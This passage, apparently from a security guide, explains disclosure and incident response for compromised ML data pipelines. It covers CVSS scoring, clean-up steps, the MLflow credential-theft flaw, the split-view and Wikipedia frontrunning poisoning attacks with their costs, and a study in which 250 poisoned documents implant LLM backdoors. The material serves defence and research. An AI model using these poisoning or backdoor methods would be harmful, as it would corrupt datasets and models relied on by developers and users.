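It multiplies the result by 6.42 to get the impact:

6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

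It then works out how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

The two results add up to about 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

The maintainers choose 7.5 because docparse doesn't run the overwritten files, so taking over the machine depends on how each operator has set it up. Another CNA could reasonably choose a higher score, because someone who can overwrite files can often break a program or get it to run their code. If the maintainers also rated confidentiality and availability as high, the score would be 9.8, the same as for the similar flaw in Unstructured.

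The CVE record can't describe how the flaw combines with A's writable scheduler folder, because A's permissions are private. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys told the CVE Program's forum that records should better represent how attackers combine weaknesses. Even if they did, A would have to identify this combination itself.

The score also leaves out altered training data. CVSS gives high integrity, confidentiality and availability impacts the same weight, so a flaw that only let an attacker crash docparse would also score 7.5. An operator can recover from a crash by restarting the program, but installing version 2.7 won't repair A's corpus or the models trained on it.

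A can adjust the score for its own situation. CVSS lets an organisation rate integrity as especially important, which multiplies the integrity value by 1.5. This raises the impact to 5.39 and the score to 9.3. Docparse would move up A's list of urgent repairs, but A still couldn't tell from the score which documents to check or which models used them.

In September, participants in a CVE Program board discussion noted that instructions for fixing a flaw may not be enough if users also need to investigate. For that reason, the docparse maintainers use the "solution" field to tell users to check their old files as well as upgrade, and they give the release date of version 2.0 in the advisory.

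## Repairing the pipeline and checking the data and models it produced

When the docparse advisory comes out on day 40, operator A can install version 2.7 within minutes. After that, a crafted PDF can't overwrite A's files. But the new version won't undo anything an attacker changed while the old one was running, and any password an attacker stole in that time will still work. A has to find out whether an attacker did either, which takes much longer than installing the patch.

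In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires US federal agencies to patch the riskiest flaws first and, in certain cases, to check whether an attacker got into a system before the patch. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, encouraging other organisations to take similar steps. The operator of a data pipeline also has to check the stored data and the models trained on it.

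### The clean-up procedure

The last column of the table lists the information an operator needs to have recorded before the advisory, because operators usually can't reconstruct it afterwards.

| Step | What the operator does | Records it needs from before |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find every copy | Searches servers, container images, notebooks and pasted code for the component | A bill of materials for each system; searchable source code |
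| 2. Patch or isolate | Installs the fix, or stops the component from opening strangers' files | The owner of each job; clean images for rebuilding machines |
| 3. Replace credentials | Revokes every key, token and password the component could reach, and issues new ones | A list of what each machine and account can reach |
| 4. Fix the exposure window | Works out when the vulnerable version first and last ran | Deployment history, with versions and dates |
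| 5. Trace the data | Lists the files the component processed, and the datasets and training runs that used the results | A log entry for each file; the dataset snapshot used in each run |
| 6. Verify the data | Compares stored files with earlier hashes or a backup | Hashes and backups that the component could not change |
| 7. Decide what to redo | Chooses whether to re-ingest data, retrain models or accept the risk | Original files; checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training |
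| 8. Tell recipients | Warns everyone who received the data or a model trained on it | A list of who received which version |

How much the operator needs to do depends on what the flaw allowed. If an attacker could only crash a parser, the operator can normally stop after step 2. If an attacker could write files or run code, the operator needs to complete all eight steps. A flaw that only lets attackers read files can still put the data at risk, because they might find a credential that lets them change it later.

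Steps 2 and 3 can go wrong if the operator rushes them. Rebuilding a machine destroys the evidence on it, so the operator should first copy the logs and, if it suspects an attack, the disks. It should revoke credentials immediately if it knows someone has stolen them, but put the new ones only on clean machines, where the attacker can't read them.

The window in step 4 opens when the operator first runs a vulnerable version, which may be months after its release. It closes when the operator has patched or isolated the last copy. An engineer who later restarts a job from an old container image can reopen the window without noticing.

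### The MLflow case

In August 2026, attackers used a flaw in MLflow, a model-tracking tool, to steal cloud credentials. MLflow can send a webhook, an automatic web request, when something happens to a stored model. Its function for testing webhooks sent a request to an address the user chose and showed the reply. According to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, anyone who could reach a server with the default settings could use this function without logging in.

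An attacker could therefore make the server request internal addresses that outsiders can't reach, which is called server-side request forgery. On a cloud machine, one of these addresses belongs to the metadata service, which supplies the machine with its cloud credentials. MLflow's developers had added a check for internal addresses in version 3.10.0, but it examined only the original address, and the server would still follow a redirect to an internal one. OSV's *CVE-2026-2393* (2026), published in May, describes an earlier flaw of the same type in MLflow's webhooks.

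| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | A researcher reports the flaw |
| 26 June | A second finder reports it independently |
| 20 July | GitHub reserves a CVE ID |
| 2 August | The flaw becomes public |
| 17 August | GitHub publishes the CVE record, and attacks begin within hours |
| 19 August | CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities |
| 2 September | Deadline for US federal agencies to act |

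The two report dates come from SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-64849*, and the disclosure date from Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026). Both news reports link the attacks to the assignment of the CVE ID, but the CVE Program's *MLflow* (2026) shows that GitHub had reserved the ID four weeks earlier, so publication of the record more likely triggered them. Operators that waited for a CVE alert had only hours to respond, while those that followed the project directly may have had two weeks.

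The evidence of attacks came from the security company watchTowr's honeypots, which are decoy servers that record what attackers try. They can show that attackers wanted cloud credentials, but not how many real operators lost them. MLflow has more than 60 million downloads a month, but Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily he would be cautious about estimating exposure from downloads alone. Copies of MLflow can run in research and development as well as production, and many organisations don't have an accurate list of them.

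WatchTowr told operators to patch exposed systems first, review their audit logs, and check whether anyone could have taken sensitive credentials. CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to patch and, in its catalogue entry (reproduced by stack.watch, 2026), directed them to its forensic triage requirements. An agency that patched on the last day could have been open to attack for 16 days after the attacks began, so it would have had good reason to look for an intruder.

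Operators that couldn't upgrade to the fixed version, 3.15.0, could block access to the server from untrusted networks or turn on MLflow's optional login. The original record listed every version before 3.15.0 as affected, but a later description in Rapid7's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) starts the range at 3.3.0, which helps operators work out when they were exposed. According to the later description, an attacker needed valid credentials if the login was on. An operator that had used the login throughout would therefore mainly need to consider attackers who already had accounts.

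After upgrading MLflow, an operator still had to revoke any stolen credentials and search its cloud provider's logs for their use from unfamiliar addresses. If the credentials gave write access to the storage that held a training corpus, the operator had to check the corpus too. SecureLayer7 adds that an attacker could use the flaw itself to send changes to some internal services, so the operator had to check those as well.

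### Fixes for people who can't simply upgrade

Upgrading one package in a pipeline can break others that depend on the old version, so component providers sometimes offer another form of protection. One example is PyArrow, a Python library for reading Parquet and related formats. On 8 November 2023, Pitrou announced in *CVE-2023-47248* (2023) that a malicious data file could run code when PyArrow opened it. The flaw affected every version from 0.14.0 to 14.0.0. Parquet is normally safer than pickle, but PyArrow could load a pickle stored in the file's description of a custom column type.

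The fixed version, 14.0.1, contained only this security fix (Apache Arrow, 2023), which reduced the risk that upgrading from 14.0.0 would break something. For people on older versions, the project recommended a separate package (PyPI, *pyarrow_hotfix*) that works with all the affected versions and makes PyArrow stop with an error when a file contains such a pickle.

However, the hotfix has no effect until a program imports it. An operator with 30 jobs that use PyArrow might install it on every machine and still leave most of the jobs vulnerable. A scanner that only lists packages doesn't show which jobs import the hotfix, so the operator has to check each job's code or run each job on a harmless test file and see whether it stops. According to a change request on GitHub, the pandas developers built a similar block into their library, so people who combined the latest pandas with an older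 PyArrow did not have to edit their programs.

Hugging Face removed a dangerous feature from its Datasets library, which had run Python scripts to load some datasets. It first added a warning and a setting to turn the scripts off, according to Hugging Face's *github huggingface/datasets 2.16.0*, and said that the next major release would require users' explicit permission to run them. It also provided Parquet copies of most of the old datasets, so that people could load them without the scripts. Version 4.0.0 dropped support for the scripts in 2025, according to the release notes copied by NewReleases.

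This protects users who would have given permission without reading the script. But it broke existing programs, and some people responded by undoing the fix. A workaround suggested in the forum thread *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* was to install a version below 4.0.0, which brings back the old risk. Another thread, *Cannot load Conll2003*, also offered a better option, a copy of the dataset that needs no script. If no such copy exists, an operator can read the script, run it once on an isolated machine and save the result as Parquet.

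The removal did not protect Hugging Face's own servers. In July 2026, attackers used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its processing machines, partly through a loader that still accepted code from datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers collected cloud and cluster credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. An operator that removes a feature from one product should therefore search its internal systems for the same feature.

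Hugging Face closed the two routes the attackers had used, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials, SecurityWeek reported. The company also verified that its container images and published packages were clean. For public models and datasets, it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. This is a weaker assurance, and its value depends on what records the company had to compare them with.

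### Checking operator A's documents

Operator A has the same problem on a smaller scale. It installed docparse 2.0 a month after release and version 2.7 on day 40, so its exposure window lasted a little over fourteen months. In that time it took in 40 million documents, and 1.2 million of them (3%) were PDFs from outside.

Any of those 1.2 million PDFs could have carried an attack, and the damage could be anywhere in the corpus because docparse had permission to write to all of it. An attacker's PDF could have replaced text from an ordinary web page, or a document that A collected before the window opened. The attacker would have had to guess the right file names, which is harder for a corpus document than for a scheduler script with a standard name. A closed the scheduler's folder to writes on day 14, but the corpus stayed writable until day 40.

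Suppose A kept the original PDFs and a log entry for each file, with its source and hash, the time, the docparse version, the machine and the resulting document. A can write a short program that lists the attachment names in each PDF without unpacking anything. At 20 PDFs a second, one machine would finish in about 17 hours. If no name leads outside the working folder, A can reasonably stop there.

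Suppose the program finds six PDFs with such names, which together point to 200 documents in the corpus. A compares those documents with the hashes it recorded when it first stored them, and restores any that have changed. It then uses its snapshot records to see which training runs included them.

The result would have been much worse if one of the six PDFs had replaced a scheduler script. The attacker could then have run any code on A's machines, changed any document and edited the logs stored there. A would have to compare the whole corpus with hashes kept somewhere those machines couldn't write. This is still practical, because 40 million SHA-256 hashes, at 32 bytes each, take up only 1.28 GB. The log entries, at about 300 bytes each, would take up another 12 GB.

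If A has neither logs nor the original files, it can't tell which documents started as PDFs and has no PDFs to scan. It has to treat all 40 million documents as suspect, 33 times the number of PDFs. Downloading them again at 200 a second would take about two days, but some of the pages will have changed or disappeared. If that happened to 10% of them, A would have 4 million documents it could neither confirm nor replace.

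A could check a random sample instead, which works for widespread damage. But an attacker who wants to stay hidden will change as little as possible, and a sample can easily miss a few changed documents. If an attacker had changed 200 of the 40 million documents, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including any of them. A would need to check about 600,000 documents to raise the chance to 95%.

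| Question | With logs, originals and hashes | With none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Which files could have carried an attack? | 1.2 million PDFs, reduced to six by the scan | Any of the 40 million |
| Which documents need checking? | 200, unless the attacker ran code | The whole corpus |
| What does A re-ingest? | The documents that changed | Everything it can't compare with a backup |
| Which models are in doubt? | Those trained on a changed document | Every model trained on the corpus since the window opened |

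### Deciding whether to retrain

Replacing a document in the corpus is easy, but a model already trained on it keeps what it learned. If A has the altered text, it can often tell what the attacker wanted. Links to a gambling site are probably spam, and A might accept the risk. If the same odd phrase appears in all 200 documents, always followed by insecure code, someone has probably tried to plant a backdoor. A can test the model with that phrase, although getting secure code back wouldn't prove that the attempt failed.

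A rough calculation can help A decide whether to retrain. Suppose that retraining costs $2 million and that releasing a model with a backdoor would cost A and its customers $50 million. Retraining is worth the money if the chance of a backdoor is above 4%. The chance is probably far lower than that after a clean scan, but it may be far higher if A has found the repeated phrase. Without logs, A has little basis for choosing between estimates of 0.1% and 10%, which lead to opposite decisions.

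Retraining may cost less if A saved checkpoints and recorded the order in which the model read the data. If the first altered document came 70% of the way through training, A can go back to a checkpoint from just before then and repeat the last 30% for about $600,000. This would lower the threshold to 1.2%.

Retraining on the same unchecked corpus would waste money, because any altered documents would still be there. An operator without records should first rebuild its corpus from a backup made before the window opened, or leave out whatever it can't verify. If the current model does low-risk work, A could keep using it until the next planned training run, which would use the cleaned data. Keeping a model in use is harder to justify if it writes code or controls other systems.

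Official guidance is more useful for preparing for an attack than for deciding when to retrain a model afterward. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint advice from CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and international partners in May 2025. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) lists its ten practices, which include protecting the integrity of data in storage and transit, and using digital signatures to authenticate revisions. Following them would give an operator much of what it needs for step 6. The law firm Alston & Bird's *NSA, CISA, FBI, and International Partners Issue Joint Guidance* (2025) also recommends updating incident response plans and auditing existing AI projects. None of the ten practices covers when to retrain a model after an attacker has altered its data.

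The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group with more than 40 partners, deals more directly with attacks in progress. Its AI Incident Response Framework, released in November 2025, includes playbooks for risks specific to AI systems. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes the framework as guidance on detecting, containing and remediating threats such as data poisoning. The announcement does not mention retraining or give a threshold for it. A single threshold would be hard to justify anyway, since the costs and the possible harm differ so much between models.

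Organisations that received A's corpus have to make the same decision about their own models, and they know less than A. On day 40, A told them to record which version they have. Once A has finished checking, it should send them the altered documents' document numbers, the snapshots that contain them, and the original and altered text, so that they can test for the same backdoor. If A has no logs, it can only give them the dates of the exposure window and say that it doesn't know which documents, if any, an attacker changed.

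## When the flaw is in a dataset and not in software

When operator A warns other organisations about altered documents in its corpus, it becomes a component provider, because they built on its data just as A built on docparse. Warning people about a dataset is harder than warning them about a library. Many public datasets have no company behind them and no version numbers, and no patch can remove a document from copies that people have already downloaded. Sometimes the maintainers don't store the data. A finder can still follow the usual disclosure steps, but has to work out who could carry out each one.

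In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues faced these problems with ten datasets at once. Hundreds of earlier papers had studied how poisoned data affects a model, but they generally assumed that an attacker could alter the training data. Carlini's team tested that assumption and found two ways to alter the data.

### How an outsider can change a dataset

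Large image datasets often consist of links to images rather than the images themselves. LAION-5B, for instance, is a list of web addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download each image from its original website. Maintainers publish lists because storing hundreds of terabytes is expensive and copying other people's images raises legal and privacy problems.

The list stays the same after publication, but the images behind it can change. A domain name expires when its owner stops paying for it, and whoever buys it next can put a different image at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new image with the old caption. The team called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the downloader see different data.

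The second weakness affects datasets built from regular copies of a site that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time will probably be gone before anyone copies the page. But Wikipedia publishes complete copies, called dumps, on a known schedule. The English Wikipedia dump started on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied articles in order of their ID numbers, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a particular article and edit that article just before. A moderator might undo the edit minutes later, but the dump would keep it permanently. The team called this frontrunning poisoning.

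### What the attacks would cost

In 2022 the team looked up every domain in the ten datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. A revised table with 2023 figures gives a slightly lower range for the same datasets, 0.01% to 0.61%. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, roughly 40,000 or 75,000 images respectively.

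Older datasets were easier to attack because more of their domains had expired, but new ones were also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released while the team was writing the paper. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, and on the day of release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

An attacker gains nothing by poisoning a dataset that nobody downloads any more, so the team checked for downloads by buying six expired domains from each dataset and logging the requests to them. It counted a download only if a single IP address had requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and had made few unrelated requests. By this cautious measure, it found more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

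The team also tested whether so few images would matter. It trained an image-recognition model on a private copy of LAION-400M in which it had replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, for each of 20 targets. For half the targets, the team tried to make the model mistake a harmless picture for some other object, and this worked for 60% of them. For the other half, it tried to make a safety filter label a harmless picture as sexual or otherwise unsafe, and this worked for 90%.

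For Wikipedia, the team could usually predict to within about half an hour when the job would copy an article. From this and the time moderators took to undo edits, the team estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. The median for the other languages it studied was 8.2%. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to edit on that scale, so these figures are better read as the chance that one well-timed edit ends up in the copy.

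### Testing without poisoning anything

The team never served anyone a poisoned image. Its servers returned a "not found" error for every image request, so downloading tools skipped the image as they would have if the domain had still been unregistered. Each domain's home page explained the study and offered to return the domain if its owner had let it lapse by accident, but nobody asked for one back.

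The researchers made no edits to Wikipedia. They used 18 months of public edit history to work out how quickly moderators respond. This was less accurate than planting false edits and timing their removal, but it did no harm to the encyclopedia or its volunteers.

They also looked for signs that someone had already used the split-view attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), an older dataset for which they had the original images, one domain had both a new owner and changed images, but the owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains that hosted a changed image, so they could have missed a small attack.

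### Telling ten maintainers

The team notified the maintainers of all ten datasets and suggested that they publish a SHA-256 hash of every image. The maintainers of six datasets did so: CC3M, its larger successor Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes. As of the paper's 2024 version, VGG Face had no hashes and COYO-700M had only a weaker kind.

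Hashes protect users only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub had no official download tool, and when the team examined the six most popular unofficial scripts for each, only one per dataset could verify the hashes. For the larger datasets, about three quarters of the requests came from one program, img2dataset. The team wrote a patch that lets img2dataset check each image against its hash and discard any that don't match. This was probably the most useful part of the disclosure, because one change to a shared tool could protect people who had never heard of the attack.

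The team also told researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, who acknowledged the problem before the paper came out. The 2024 version reports no change to how Wikipedia makes its dumps, so operators should assume the timing is still predictable unless Wikimedia has documented a change.

Telling ten maintainers could not protect datasets that did not exist yet. Three more image datasets came out after the paper first appeared, and none included hashes. The problem is more like a CWE weakness than a single vulnerability, because the mistake can recur in each new dataset. Official advice may reach more of the people who build datasets. CPO Magazine reported that the joint guidance on AI data security from May 2025 describes both attacks.

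The conference reviewers accepted the paper but objected that the split-view attack works only where a standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that nearly every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. For disclosure, their answer seems right, because a maintainer needs to hear about a missing protection even if security engineers have known for decades how to add it.

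### What hashes and delays cost

The maintainer computes a SHA-256 hash of each image when first collecting it and publishes the hash beside the image's address and caption. The downloader computes the hash of the image it receives and keeps the image only if the two hashes match. An attacker can't realistically make a different image with the same hash, so changed images don't get into the training set.

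But the check also rejects harmless changes. If a website shrinks a photograph, saves it in another format or replaces it with a sharper copy, the hash changes completely. The team compared CC3M's original images from 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023:

| Images in CC3M | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online and identical to the original | 1.1 million |
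| Still online but changed | 1.8 million |

Anyone who enforced the hashes would therefore lose more than 60% of the images still available, and almost all of the lost images would probably be harmless. LAION-400M's maintainers made checking the hashes optional for this reason. COYO-700M has perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone resizes an image, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match one.

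A hash also can't detect a change that predates it. LAION assembled LAION-5B in 2022 but computed the image hashes in early 2023, after hearing about the attack. If an attacker had replaced an image in between, the hash would match the attacker's version. Maintainers should compute hashes while collecting the data.

For Wikipedia, the team suggested two defences based on timing. The first is to copy the articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from an attacker who makes one edit and hopes it lasts. This would take little effort, but an attacker could get around it by repeatedly restoring the edit. The second is to copy each article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Moderators undo about half of malicious edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so waiting would leave about a fifth as much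 vandalism in the dump, but every dump would be a day older, and Wikipedia would have to decide whose corrections to trust. Both defences would be less effective in languages with few moderators.

Common Crawl is harder to protect because it has no moderators and no trusted original to compare pages with. A downloader could accept only content that appears on many unrelated sites, but would then lose most of what makes a web crawl useful.

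### Why a percentage is a poor measure of severity

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides evidence that tampering with even 0.01% of a dataset can be dangerous, and that a larger dataset does not dilute the danger. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published the paper in October 2025. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do.

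Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

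| Model | Poisoned documents | Share of training tokens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% | Backdoor worked |
| 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% | Backdoor worked |

The team found the same pattern when it trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the fine-tuning tests, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

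These results don't show that 250 web pages would give an attacker control of a commercial assistant. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safety training. The largest model was also small by current standards. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor, and the team did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages.

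Still, the study undermines any severity rating based on a percentage. A's 200 altered documents are only 0.0005% of its corpus, but 200 is between the number that failed in this experiment and the number that worked, and a different kind of backdoor might need fewer or more. An advisory should therefore give the number of altered items and say whether they have anything in common.

The study also makes partial defences look weaker. If Wikipedia's random ordering stopped 90% of malicious edits, an attacker who made 2,500 edits could still get about 250 into the dump, unless moderators noticed the pattern and blocked the accounts. Anthropic argues that getting text into a training set was always a bigger obstacle for attackers than the amount of text they needed. That obstacle gives private data some protection, but Carlini's team had already shown that an outsider can cheaply get content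 into public datasets.

### Live credentials in Common Crawl

Sometimes a dataset endangers the people whose information is in it rather than the models trained on it. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search of Common Crawl's public December 2024 archive by Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked credentials. Despite the title, the company did not search DeepSeek's own files. It scanned 400 terabytes of data from 2.67 billion web pages and found 11,908 keys and passwords that still worked.

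Developers had put these credentials in the public code of web pages, and Common Crawl's crawler collected them with the pages. Many appeared more than once, and one key was on 1,871 subdomains. Nearly 1,500 belonged to customers of the email-marketing service Mailchimp, and an attacker could have used them to send phishing messages or steal data.

Truffle Security normally tries to help each affected organisation replace its keys. This time it would have had to explain the problem to about 12,000 website owners, most of whom had not built their own sites, and its emails might have looked like spam. Instead, it contacted the companies that had issued the most keys, and they revoked or replaced several thousand.

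This was a sensible choice, because an issuer can cancel a key without the website owner understanding what went wrong. Cancelling a key also makes every copy harmless, including copies in old archives and trained models. Very few dataset flaws can be fixed so completely. But only several thousand of the 11,908 keys were cancelled, so many may still have worked when the company published its findings, and anyone with the archive and a similar scanner could have looked for them.

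Truffle Security did not ask Common Crawl to remove the credentials, arguing that the archive is meant to be a faithful copy of the public web. Removing them would not have helped much, since people had already downloaded the archive and the credentials were still on the original pages.

### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

The illegal images that the Stanford Internet Observatory found through LAION-5B in 2023 were a harder case, because nobody could make the existing copies harmless from a distance. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported the findings in December, about three months after the work began, according to Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. Thiel found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After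 Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers compared fingerprints of the files with databases of known abuse material, without looking at the images. They then reported the web addresses to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada. Unlike LAION, these organisations could work to get the images taken off the websites that hosted them.

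But LAION controlled the list, and nobody from Stanford told it in advance. LAION (2024) says it learned of the report from Bloomberg one day before publication. It took the dataset offline at once and complained that Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. 404 Media also received the study before it came out.

LAION's complaint seems fair. Stanford could not safely have sent LAION a list of working links, but it could have shared hashes, as Thiel did in February and April 2024. An earlier warning might have let LAION withdraw the dataset before people learned from the publicity what was in it. The larger problem was the copies people already had, which LAION could only ask them to delete. Those people included the makers of the image generator Midjourney, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

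LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Child-protection organisations had given LAION about 16 million hashes of known abuse material, which it compared with the image hashes it had computed as a defence against poisoning after Carlini's disclosure. This let it find and remove 2,236 links without opening any of them.

LAION describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the links to material known to its partners, and says many were probably dead. The dataset could still have included links to other such material, because an exact hash can't match a resized copy and no list includes images that nobody has reported. LAION partly made up for this by also removing about 65 million entries that its software rated as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious words.

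Removing so many entries also let LAION announce the fix without revealing which links were illegal. Publishing the 2,236 links would have given people a directory of abuse images. Instead, LAION told holders of the old dataset to compare their copy with the new one and delete everything missing from the new version. The illegal links are hidden among tens of millions of other removed entries. People have to state their affiliation before they can get the new version, which could give LAION a list of users to contact if another flaw is found.

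The table compares the cases.

| Case | Who could fix it | Who already held copies | Where someone recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired domains in image datasets | Maintainers, by publishing hashes; downloaders, by checking them | Earlier downloaders, whose copies may predate any attack | The paper and a MITRE ATLAS case study, which PromptRiskDB's *Web-Scale Data Poisoning* reproduces |
| Timed edits to Wikipedia | Wikimedia, by changing how it makes dumps | Anyone who used an earlier dump | The paper |
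| Credentials in Common Crawl | The companies that issued the keys | Anyone with the December 2024 archive | Truffle Security's website |
| Illegal images in LAION-5B | The websites hosting the images; LAION, for its list; each holder, for its own copy | Makers of image generators and an unknown number of others | LAION's notices and Incident 624 in the AI Incident Database |

An ordinary package scanner would not have alerted an operator to any of these problems. Whether a poisoned dataset can receive a CVE ID is still unsettled, so operators have to rely more on the maintainer's own advisory.

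### An advisory template for datasets

The template below covers what someone with a copy of the dataset needs to know. The last column shows what operator A might write if it found that an attacker had altered all 200 documents and that each contained the same odd phrase followed by insecure code. The snapshot numbers are invented.

| Field | What to write | Operator A's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The dataset's name and every affected snapshot, with dates; never only "latest" | Web corpus, snapshots 41 to 44. Snapshot 40 and earlier are unaffected. |
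| What happened | How the data changed, and how the maintainer knows | An attacker overwrote documents through CVE-1900-10001 in docparse. A compared them with hashes stored on a separate machine. |
| Affected items | How many, what they have in common, and how to find them | 200 of 40 million documents, all containing the same phrase; document numbers available on request |
| Hash | SHA-256 hashes for the affected items and the replacement | Hashes of the altered and original documents, for recipients; hash of snapshot 45, published here |
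| Replacement | A clean snapshot, or a safe way to repair an old copy | Snapshot 45, which restores the originals |
| If you hold a copy | What to stop using, delete or keep | Stop training on snapshots 41 to 44, and check any dataset you made from them. Tell anyone you gave a copy to. |
| If you have trained on it | What the change might do to a model, and how to test for it | The model may write insecure code after the phrase. Ask A for the phrase and test prompts, and have a person review the model's code until you decide whether to retrain. |
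| Still unknown | Anything the maintainer could not establish | Whether 200 documents are enough to create a working backdoor |
| Contact | Where to ask questions and find updates | A's security address and the corpus's download page |

The entry under "if you hold a copy" has to fit the kind of flaw. A recipient of A's corpus might keep one altered snapshot offline as evidence, but someone with illegal images must not keep them. When LAION withdrew the dataset, it noted that Hamburg's data protection commissioner had told it the GDPR requires such images to be deleted immediately (LAION, 2023).

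A leaves the phrase out of the public advisory because anyone who knew it could try it on models still in use. It should send the phrase privately to the organisations on its recipient list and agree a date for publishing it. Anyone with snapshots 40 and 44 may still find the phrase by comparing them, much as attackers compare software before and after a patch.
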